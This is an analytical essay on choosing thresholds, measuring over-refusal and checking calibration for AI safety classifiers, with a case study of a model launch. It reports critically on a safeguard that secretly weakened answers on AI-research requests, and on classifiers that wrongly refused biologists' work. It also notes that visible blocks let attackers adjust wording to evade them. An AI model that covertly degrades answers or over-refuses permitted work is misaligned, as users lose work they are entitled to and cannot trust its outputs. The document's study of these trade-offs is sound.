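A minimum precision suits actions that need a justification for each flag. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide to classifiers that find errors in AI agents' logs, Husain and Saha (2026) want at least 80% precision and 80% recall before using a classifier for automated alerts. Their suggested procedure reports failure if no threshold meets both minimums, rather than relaxing one. That instruction would matter a lot for a guard, because at a base rate of 0.1%, 80% precision at 80% recall requires a false-positive rate of 0.02%, a hundredth of the hypothetical guard's.

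Precision can also fall below the floor if the guard stays the same but harmful requests become rarer. At the high threshold, precision is 50% when the base rate is 0.1%, but 9% when the base rate is 0.01%. A deployer who relies on the floor to justify closing accounts has to keep reviewing flags to check that precision still meets it.

Review capacity is the simplest of the five to apply. If a team can read 5,000 flags a day, the deployer ranks a typical day's requests by score and sets the threshold at the 5,000th-highest. This requires no labels, no base rate and no estimate of how bad each kind of error is. But it doesn't show whether reviewing 5,000 requests is enough. And if the deployer keeps resetting the threshold to hold the queue at 5,000, an attack that floods the system with harmful requests raises the threshold, so more of them go unflagged.

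Review capacity works better as an upper limit on flags than as a number to reach. *OTLP* (2024) describes a method for choosing thresholds under constraints. In one example, which allowed at most 200 flags on the validation data, the method maximized F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and chose a threshold of 0.1 over the default of 0.5. On test data with 49 positives among 28,197 items, the new threshold caught 41 positives with six false alarms, for 47 flags in total, while the default caught 37 with three false alarms. Flagging 200 test items would have given reviewers at least 151 false alarms to read and caught at most eight more positives than the new threshold did.

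### Highest F1

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 implicitly sets how heavily false positives count relative to false negatives, and that weighting depends on the dataset. Software often chooses thresholds this way because it requires no decisions from the user.

If the guard flags K requests, T of them correctly, and the dataset contains H harmful requests, then F1 is 2T/(K + H). Suppose the guard flags requests one at a time, starting with the highest score. Flagging a request that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. F1 therefore peaks when the next request's probability is half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this for calibrated scores in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*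 (2023) reaches the same result by setting a derivative to zero. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes F1 for a calibrated guard can't exceed 0.5.

Suppose the best F1 on a balanced benchmark is 0.96. The threshold that achieves it is half that, a probability of 0.48. At a 50% base rate, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.92 and is the right threshold if a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm. If the deployer keeps the same likelihood-ratio cutoff on live traffic, where about 0.1% of requests are harmful, a request at the cutoff has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. Flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least about 1,080 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose that ratio, which results from the benchmark's share of harmful items.

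The low and middle thresholds have the same error rates as the two guards whose F1 ranking reversed earlier. The high threshold has the lowest F1 of the three on the balanced benchmark, at 0.75, but by far the highest in live traffic, at 0.55. Someone tuning for F1 would therefore choose the low threshold on the benchmark and the high one on live traffic.

Lipton and colleagues also found that an item with a probability of 0.1 can be worth flagging in one batch and not in another, because the threshold depends on how well the classifier does on everything else. If a classifier is useless and gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1. A guard with a separate F1-tuned threshold for each category of harm could therefore flag requests most readily in the category where it is worst at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

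### Different thresholds for different actions

All five rules so far assume one action, but a wrong block, a wrong downgrade to a weaker model and a wrong entry in a review queue don't cost the same. Say that wrongly blocking a request costs 1 unit and wrongly sending it to a weaker model costs 0.1. A missed harmful request costs 100, and a harmful request that the weaker model answers costs 20. (These prices are invented.) The deployer can apply the cost rule twice at a base rate of 0.1%:

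- Sending a request to the weaker model instead of passing it saves 80 if it is harmful and costs 0.1 if it is benign. The likelihood ratio has to exceed (0.1/80) × 999, or 1.25.
- Blocking it instead of sending it to the weaker model saves a further 20 if it is harmful and costs a further 0.9 if it is benign. The ratio has to exceed (0.9/20) × 999, or 45.

With the three thresholds available, the best design blocks requests that score above the high threshold and sends those between the low and high thresholds to the weaker model. Its loss is 16,933 units a day, compared with 28,394 for the best design with a single threshold and a single action, which sends everything above the low threshold to the weaker model. The two-threshold design blocks 0.06% of benign requests and gives weaker answers to 5.94%, so a single false-positive limit for both actions would be badly wrong for one of them.

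Reviewers or a slower classifier can also handle the middle band. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) show how to choose the two thresholds so that both error rates stay under their caps with high probability. Their method leaves items in the middle undecided, to be assessed further, and keeps that group as small as possible. They tested it on data from COMPAS, a score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. When an ordinary Neyman–Pearson classifier capped one error rate at 25%, the other was well above 25%. With a middle band, both rates were centred below 25%.

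The guarantee still holds under label shift, which makes it attractive for guards. But it covers errors only among the items that get a decision, so a classifier could meet both caps while leaving a large share of harmful requests undecided, and someone would still have to deal with those. When harm is rare, the size of the undecided middle band also depends almost entirely on benign traffic. For the hypothetical guard, 19,681 requests a day fall between the middle and high thresholds, and 300 of them are harmful.

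That is a lot for people to read but fairly little for a second classifier. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Zhang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to detect attacks on company systems, with deliberately loose pattern-matching rules as the first filter. The first filter should be loose because the second classifier can't catch anything the filter misses. It also has to use little compute, since it runs on everything. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes probes that read the main model's internal states, which the model computes anyway, so the extra information takes almost no additional compute. At the low threshold, the hypothetical guard would send about 6% of traffic to the second classifier.

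### Anthropic's self-assessment

A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a guard that blocks people, but Anthropic reports results at that rate for a system that feeds review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which appends a short instruction after Claude responds. The same model then writes a brief assessment covering whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for these judgments. The assessment also includes a priority score for human review. Since the model already has the conversation in memory, this takes much less computation than having another model read it.

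Zhang and colleagues compared the system with a stronger classifier, another language model with instructions for spotting misuse. Of the Fable 5 conversations which that classifier considered potentially harmful, self-assessment caught 78%, and it caught 94% of the ones rated high-priority. Because both figures measure agreement with that classifier, self-assessment could miss a type of fraud that the classifier also misses and still score 78%. The comparison would also count real misuse as a false positive if self-assessment caught it and the classifier didn't. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The 78% therefore shouldn't go into the precision formula as a true-positive rate against human labels.

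At a 1% false-positive rate, a million benign conversations would still produce 10,000 wrong flags. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. Grouping helps a great deal if errors are independent. An account with 20 benign conversations has about a one in 1,000 chance of three or more wrong flags, while an account with 20 harmful ones is almost certain to reach three. But errors within an account are rarely independent. A toxicologist's conversations, for example, will tend to be wrongly flagged for the same reason every day.

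The action a classifier triggers can even change its detection rate. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using self-assessment to block attacks live cut attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. A silent flag doesn't give them that feedback, but it doesn't stop the answer either. Two deployers that accept the same false-positive rate can also have very different amounts of protection. Of four model sizes that 凤凰网 compares at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

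### Severe but rare harms

The cost rule can justify many false alarms when a miss might be catastrophic. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, addressed risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that the worst cases could be significantly worse. A wrongly refused question is a small loss by comparison, though not always a trivial one, and the user can usually ask again or go elsewhere, while nobody can reverse an epidemic. The argument gets stronger as models become more capable, because they give attackers more help. A commentary on one of Anthropic's system cards, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that the company increased its classifiers' safety margin as cyber capabilities rose.

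One objection is that these costs are guesses, and people can justify any threshold by changing their guesses. The cost of a miss is the cost of the catastrophe times the chance that one missed request leads to it, and nobody has measured that chance. Even if a wrong block costs $1 and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, we can't calculate the cost of a miss without knowing that chance.

| Chance that a miss leads to catastrophe | Expected cost of a miss | Cheapest choice |
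|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | $10 | High threshold |
| 1 in a billion | $100 | Middle threshold |
| 1 in 100 million | $1,000 | Low threshold |
| 1 in a million | $100,000 | Block every request |

A deployer has no available evidence to determine which row is right. Someone who already prefers a threshold can therefore pick the row that supports it, and the calculation will still look rigorous.

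This reply is convincing about the numbers, but it doesn't show that misses do little harm, and a deployer who drops the calculation still has to choose a threshold. Comparisons between harms are probably more reliable than absolute estimates of harm. A deployer can tell that missing a request for help with a pathogen is worse than missing an insult without estimating the chance of an epidemic, so the pathogen request should have a lower threshold. Applying the low threshold only to a narrow subject also limits the damage if the guess is wrong. If benign virology questions make up 0.5% of traffic, a classifier that flags a fifth of them affects only 0.1% of all requests. But nearly all of those requests come from biologists, students and doctors, who may find the tool useless for their work even though the overall false-positive rate looks excellent.

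## Measuring what wrongly refused requests cost

A deployer who can't estimate how much harm a wrong refusal does can at least try to count wrong refusals. Researchers test how often a system refuses safe prompts that look dangerous. Developers measure how many refusals a guard adds on real traffic, and they also hear from users who appeal or leave. These methods can give very different numbers for the same system.

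### Safe prompts that look dangerous

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a prompt that only seems toxic. The word "kill" is alarming, but the person asking wants to stop a program. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as the dedicated benchmarks for this problem. Both collect harmless prompts with risky wording.

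*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured over-refusal by testing a model on 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe XSTest prompts. A second language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses labelled as either kind of refusal. The final score is the average of the two benchmarks' rates, so each XSTest prompt counts about four and a half times as much as each OR-Bench prompt.

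This procedure tests a whole system. If a chatbot with a guard in front of it refuses a prompt, the label doesn't show whether the chatbot or the guard refused it. If the guard sends the prompt to a weaker model that answers it, the response counts as a direct answer, and the results don't record the downgrade. A deployer can test the guard alone by running the safe prompts through it and counting the scores at or above the threshold.

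Newer benchmarks test more than single odd-sounding questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has one benchmark of 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, and a second of conversations with several turns. The unsafe prompts check that a model still refuses what it should. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering. They found that harmful text in the documents can trigger a refusal even when the user's question is benign. A guard that reads everything the model reads could easily have the same problem.

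The benchmarks don't agree well with each other. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' over-refusal on existing test sets with their over-refusal on its own dynamic benchmark. The correlation with XSTest was weak and slightly negative (−0.16), so doing well on XSTest didn't predict doing well on the dynamic benchmark. Over-refusal also varied by subject, with models refusing an average of 16.3% of benign questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

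A specialised test can reveal a problem that a general one would average out. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each figure comes from 12 prompts, each run five times. The published 95% interval for Opus, 82% to 96%, is calculated as if the 60 trials were independent. If a model usually responds the same way to the same prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 12, and the interval widens to roughly 65% to 99%. That is still a very high refusal rate, but 12 prompts are too few to represent the range of benign requests in biology.

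### Why a benchmark rate doesn't predict a live rate

Live traffic mixes a few requests that resemble the benchmark with many that don't. Write h for the share of benign traffic that looks like the hard prompts. The live false-positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{live}} = h \times \text{FPR}_{\text{hard}} + (1-h) \times \text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose a guard flags 30% of the safe prompts in a hard benchmark and 0.1% of ordinary benign requests.

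| Share of benign traffic that resembles the benchmark | Live false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 3.1% |

The benchmark supplies only the 30%. It doesn't measure h or the rate on ordinary requests, which can account for most false flags. Suppose a second guard flags 10% of the hard prompts, a third of the first guard's rate, and 0.5% of ordinary requests. If 1% of benign traffic resembles the benchmark, the second guard flags 0.6% of benign traffic overall, compared with 0.4% for the first.

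Hard prompts are still useful for finding which words and subjects make a guard wrongly flag requests, and for checking whether a new version has fixed those errors. But they can't replace a sample of the deployment's own traffic.

A developer's published refusal rate may also leave out the guard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusals on benign prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. These results exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, so the 0% is a poor forecast of how often Fable 5.1's users would hit a safeguard.

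### Live refusal rates and their denominators

A more direct method is to run a sample of real traffic with and without the guard and count the extra refusals. When harm is rare, nearly all of these extra refusals are mistakes (about 96% for the hypothetical guard at a base rate of 0.1%), so the rise in the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate even before anyone labels the sample.

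Anthropic's researchers have published two such figures for their Constitutional Classifiers, which they train on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) reported that the classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a successor with a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. It used a fortieth of the computation of the team's baseline classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation before it.

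Rates this low are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three refusals. A deployer would need about 200,000 conversations to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value.

Whether flags are counted per request or per session can change the reported rate more than the choice of guard does. A session counts as affected if any request in it is flagged. If the hypothetical guard wrongly flagged 2% of benign requests, with independent errors, it would flag at least one request in about a third of sessions with 20 benign requests. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If exactly 5% of sessions were affected and each session had 20 requests, the share of requests flagged could be anywhere from 0.25%, if each affected session had one flag, to 5%,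 if every request in those sessions was flagged. Comparing the 5% with the 0.05% therefore doesn't show that Fable's classifiers were a hundred times stricter.

A live flag rate also doesn't show which flags were wrong, because that depends on the policy. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, flagging a vaccine researcher's request is correct if the work falls inside the forbidden area, even though the request is legitimate and blocking it is over-refusal. A developer could therefore reduce its false-positive rate by forbidding more uses, without letting any more requests through.

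### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The figure of under 5% of sessions was an average across topics that the policy treated very differently. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, and later wrote that it had launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

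The safeguards also complicated independent tests of the model. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* pointed out that scores measured without the classifiers describe a version of Fable that the public can't use, and that scores measured with them can become outdated because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

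The angriest complaints concerned a separate safeguard. When Fable detected requests about developing cutting-edge AI, it weakened its answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the secrecy and called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the limit would also hurt people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The small percentage didn't resolve either objection. Even if few answers are weakened, a user who can't tell which ones has reason to doubt all of them.

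Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. By June 11 it had revised the system card so that these requests, too, fell back to an Opus model. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

Fable 5 was offline from June 12 until July 1 because of US export controls. It returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic explained that many such flags are deliberate, because it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

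Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic then loosened its cybersecurity safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2 continues this approach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that less capable models will answer many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries, and says teams with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

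### How an average hides concentrated harm

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of all benign requests, and toxicologists send 2% of all benign requests. The guard could then be wrongly flagging anywhere from none to 25% of toxicologists' benign requests.

| False-positive rate for everyone else | Rate for the profession |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 0% | 25% |

In the bottom row, a million benign requests produce 5,000 wrong flags, all of them among the profession's 20,000 requests. A toxicologist who sends 20 requests a day has five of them wrongly refused, on average.

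An improvement in the average can hide the same thing. Say that a biology classifier causes 1,000 fallbacks a day, 850 on everyday health questions and 150 on virologists' work. An update that eliminates only the fallbacks on health questions cuts the total by 85%, but the virologists still get all 150 of theirs. These numbers are invented, but the August update to Fable 5 followed this general pattern. It helped people who wanted to understand symptoms or lab results, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development.

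The average can even improve because users leave after the guard wrongly refuses them. If half the toxicologists in the bottom row leave, the overall rate drops from 0.5% to about 0.25%, although the guard hasn't changed.

To detect wrong refusals that are concentrated in some groups, a deployer has to calculate the rate of wrong refusals by subject or by account. The share of accounts that have more than a tenth of their requests wrongly refused is probably more informative than a more precise average. Where accounts cluster by language, the same breakdown can show differences between languages.

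Anthropic did something similar for cybersecurity. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of these the classifiers blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. This measure is much closer to what a security team wants to know than a block rate over all sessions. However, it depends on which sessions the grading model classifies as defensive, and it misses people who had already stopped bringing such work to Claude.

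### Appeals and lost users

Users can report a mistaken flag on Fable 5 with a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback, or an appeal form for API requests. These reports are good for finding mistakes, since one toxicologist's complaint may reveal a class of wrongly flagged questions that a random sample of 10,000 requests would miss.

Appeals are a poor way to estimate the rate of wrong flags, because their number depends on how many people notice a flag, know how to appeal and think it worth the trouble. If 1% of people with a wrong flag appeal, 10,000 wrong flags produce 100 appeals. A more prominent appeal button could double that number. Some appeals will also come from people whose requests were harmful. A hidden safeguard, like Fable's original limit on AI research, produces hardly any appeals however often it is wrong.

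Losing users matters more to a company than receiving appeals, but it is harder to tell why users leave. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one founder's account, and his company benefits when customers use several models. Users also switch because of prices, outages and rival releases. A deployer could isolate the effect of refusals by giving randomly chosen accounts a slightly higher threshold and comparing how many stay, at least for subjects where the extra risk is tolerable.

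### Whether the price is fair

Over-refusal can reduce safety. Programmers often have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it, and a classifier that stops them leaves it available to attackers with other tools. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It considers searching source code for vulnerabilities to be mostly to defenders' advantage, and Fable 5.1 allows it for all users. The company makes a similar point about medicine: producing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom.

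There is strong evidence that Fable blocked legitimate work, since Anthropic says so itself, but much weaker evidence of the further harm. A count of blocked requests doesn't show how many patches or treatments arrived late, particularly when a weaker model answered instead. Perla's remark doesn't show that anyone moved to a model without safeguards, because anyone who left might have gone to a competitor with equally strict ones.

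Anthropic defends accepting these false positives by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, while misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Under the cost rule, wrongly downgrading a request to a good older model is also a less serious mistake than refusing it. *SSP-Bench* gives some evidence that safer models refuse more benign requests. Across the models it tested, safety scores and over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the benign questions.

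However, a correlation across models doesn't show that every wrong refusal makes a model safer. Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic removed most of its biology fallbacks within two months, apparently without giving up the coverage it cared about, so much of the original burden on biologists came from releasing early. The early release mainly benefited users outside biology.

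It is also hard to tell how much protection the wider safety margin adds. Fable 5.1's classifiers reach the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the test can't show whether a narrower margin would catch just as much. The wider margin may well be worthwhile against people who disguise what they want, but measuring that would require harder harmful examples and a count of wrong refusals at each margin width.

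Exempting vetted professionals would reduce the harm from wrongly refused requests without relaxing the classifier for everyone. Anthropic planned to begin its biology programme with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. The false-positive rate would not change for students or independent researchers outside such a programme.

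## Checking whether a guard model's scores are probabilities

Flagging a request when its probability of being harmful passes a certain threshold minimizes the expected loss from misses and false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, that threshold is about 1%. A deployer who applies it to a guard's raw score assumes that requests scored 0.01 are harmful about 1% of the time. Researchers have tested this assumption on old and new guards and usually found it false.

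### Expected calibration error

The standard test turns each score into a confidence, which is the probability the guard assigns to its predicted label. A score of 0.98 becomes 98% confidence in "unsafe", and a score of 0.02 becomes 98% confidence in "safe". With two labels, confidence is never below 50%.

The tester sorts labelled items into bins by confidence. In each bin, the average confidence should match the accuracy, which is the share of items that the guard labelled correctly. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

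$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of items in bin m, and N is the total. An invented example with 1,000 items and three bins gives an ECE of 9.5%:

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of items × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10% | 2.0% |
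| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10% | 7.0% |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the guard is overconfident. ECE doesn't show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of each gap. For the same reason, chance gaps in small samples add to ECE instead of cancelling out.

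### What a low error can hide when harm is rare

Suppose the hypothetical guard gives a score of 0.95 to every request it flags and 0.001 to every request it passes. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 4.3% of the requests scored 0.95 are harmful, so that score overstates the probability of harm by about 91 percentage points. But the guard's ECE is only about 2%, because it passes 98% of requests, nearly all of them correctly.

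The reliability diagram may not show the problem either. With 15 equal-width bins, a common choice, the top bin covers confidences from 93.3% to 100%, so it contains both the flagged requests, at 95%, and the passed ones, at 99.9%. The diagram then has a single point, at 99.8% confidence and 98.0% accuracy, which makes the model look very well calibrated.

A deployer can avoid this by binning the harm score itself instead of the confidence, and by looking separately at the scores near any threshold it might use. It also has to use data with the right base rate. On a balanced benchmark, about 98% of the same guard's flags are correct, so 0.95 would be slightly too low there. (If scores are calibrated at one base rate, a short formula can correct them for another.)

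### Audits of guard models

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guards on twelve public datasets. Six of the guards could classify both requests and responses, and the other three only responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider any ECE above 10% poor.

Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On these benchmarks, the Llama Guard models mostly erred by labeling harmful items safe. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 34.9% of the harmful requests in WildGuard's test set and flagged 4.4% of the benign ones. Where harm is rare, however, a confident "unsafe" prediction is often wrong, while almost all confident "safe" predictions are right.

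On requests rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Both can be high because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Some of the ECE probably comes from correct flags with scores that were too low. If all these requests were harmful, an F1 of 92.8% would mean that WildGuard missed about 13% of them. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, so the remaining 21 points or so would have to come from those low scores.

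Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on 62 responses from Qwen and 39.4% on 33 responses from Zephyr. With samples this small, chance could account for some of the difference.

These nine guards date from 2023 and 2024. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis) and six general-purpose language models on the same balanced sets of items. The guards had ECEs of 7.6% to 17.8%, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5%. But these four guards are no newer than those in the earlier audit.

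*Safety-Flag* is more useful for showing that pooled figures can mislead. Of the five general-purpose models in its main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones. These separate figures partly reflect the kind of mistake the model makes. It flagged 85% of benign items, and a flag on a benign item is always an error, however accurate its probability.

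Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested several newer guards. The averages below cover seven datasets.

| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 16.5% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 15.5% |
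| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 26.9% |

Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard 8B was very good at ranking harmful items above benign ones, with the best average area under the precision-recall curve of all the guards tested, but it had the highest ECE in this table.

LLaDA-Guard, which did best, is Lek and colleagues' own guard. It hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can fill them in, first assuming that the text is safe and then assuming that it is unsafe. It converts this comparison into a probability by treating the two labels as equally likely. Even if it made the comparison perfectly, its scores would be far too high for traffic in which 0.1% of requests are harmful.

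Because ECE averages over all predictions, Lek and colleagues also calculated the share of items that a guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is closer to what a deployer needs to know, but it combines confident misses with confident false alarms, which a deployer would want to see separately.

### Why published figures disagree

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation set, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8% for the same guard on the same set. Their F1 scores for it also differ (79% and 66%), so the two teams probably turned its output into labels differently. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which counts borderline items as unsafe. A published ECE therefore applies to a guard with a particular prompt and settings, and a deployer who changes either needs to measure the ECE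 again.

The type of input matters even more. Pham and colleagues found that the same small guard had an ECE of 2% to 9% on standard tests of requests and responses, but 40% to 49% on logs of AI agents' actions and on policies written by users. Every public guard they measured had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these unfamiliar inputs. Better calibration alone wouldn't have fixed this, since the small Qwen3Guard's F1 on the agent logs was only 9.8%.

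### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, T:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here s is the old score and s′ is the new one. To choose T, the deployer tries a range of values on a set of labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. At T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18.

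Temperature scaling works well when the labelled items resemble those the guard will score. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For example, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

In a harder test, Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the others. WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. On WildGuard's test set, the temperature from XSTest reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test set reduced it to 16.4%. A small sample of the deployer's own traffic may therefore be more useful than a large public benchmark.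 However, at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 requests would usually contain no harmful ones.

Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in base rate. It moves other scores towards or away from 0.5 but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, even if only one in a thousand requests with that score is harmful. A temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark can also make live scores worse. If T = 3 turns 0.01 into 0.18, a deployer with a threshold of 1% will flag many requests that it should pass.

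Some scores leave nothing for a temperature to work with. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict with a guard that gives a score directly. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a false-positive budget of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Temperature scaling can't separate tied scores, whereas it reduced the direct guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. (Sometimes the ties come only from rounding, which a deployer can avoid by storing log-odds.)

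### Contextual calibration

Language models can favour one answer because of the way a prompt is worded, whatever text they are judging. Contextual calibration tries to remove this bias without any labelled data. The deployer gives the guard a blank input, such as a space or "N/A", and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For every real request, it divides the probability of each label by the blank input's probability for that label, and rescales the results to sum to one. In terms of odds:

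$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p_{\text{blank}}(\text{safe})}{p_{\text{blank}}(\text{unsafe})}$$

The method assumes that an unbiased guard would give a blank input equal probabilities of being safe and unsafe. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that this is a poor assumption for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where a model can reasonably label "N/A" non-hateful. A blank request to a chatbot is also harmless, so a good guard should label it safe.

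WildGuard gave a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.995/0.005, or 199, for every request. A score of 0.01 rises to 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 then flags every request that originally scored above 0.005.

Liu and colleagues' results closely match this arithmetic. The table shows each guard's ECE before and after contextual calibration on OpenAI's moderation set (about 31% harmful) and the HarmBench requests (all harmful).

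| Guard | Blank input's probability of "safe" | Odds of harm multiplied by | ECE, OpenAI's set | ECE, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
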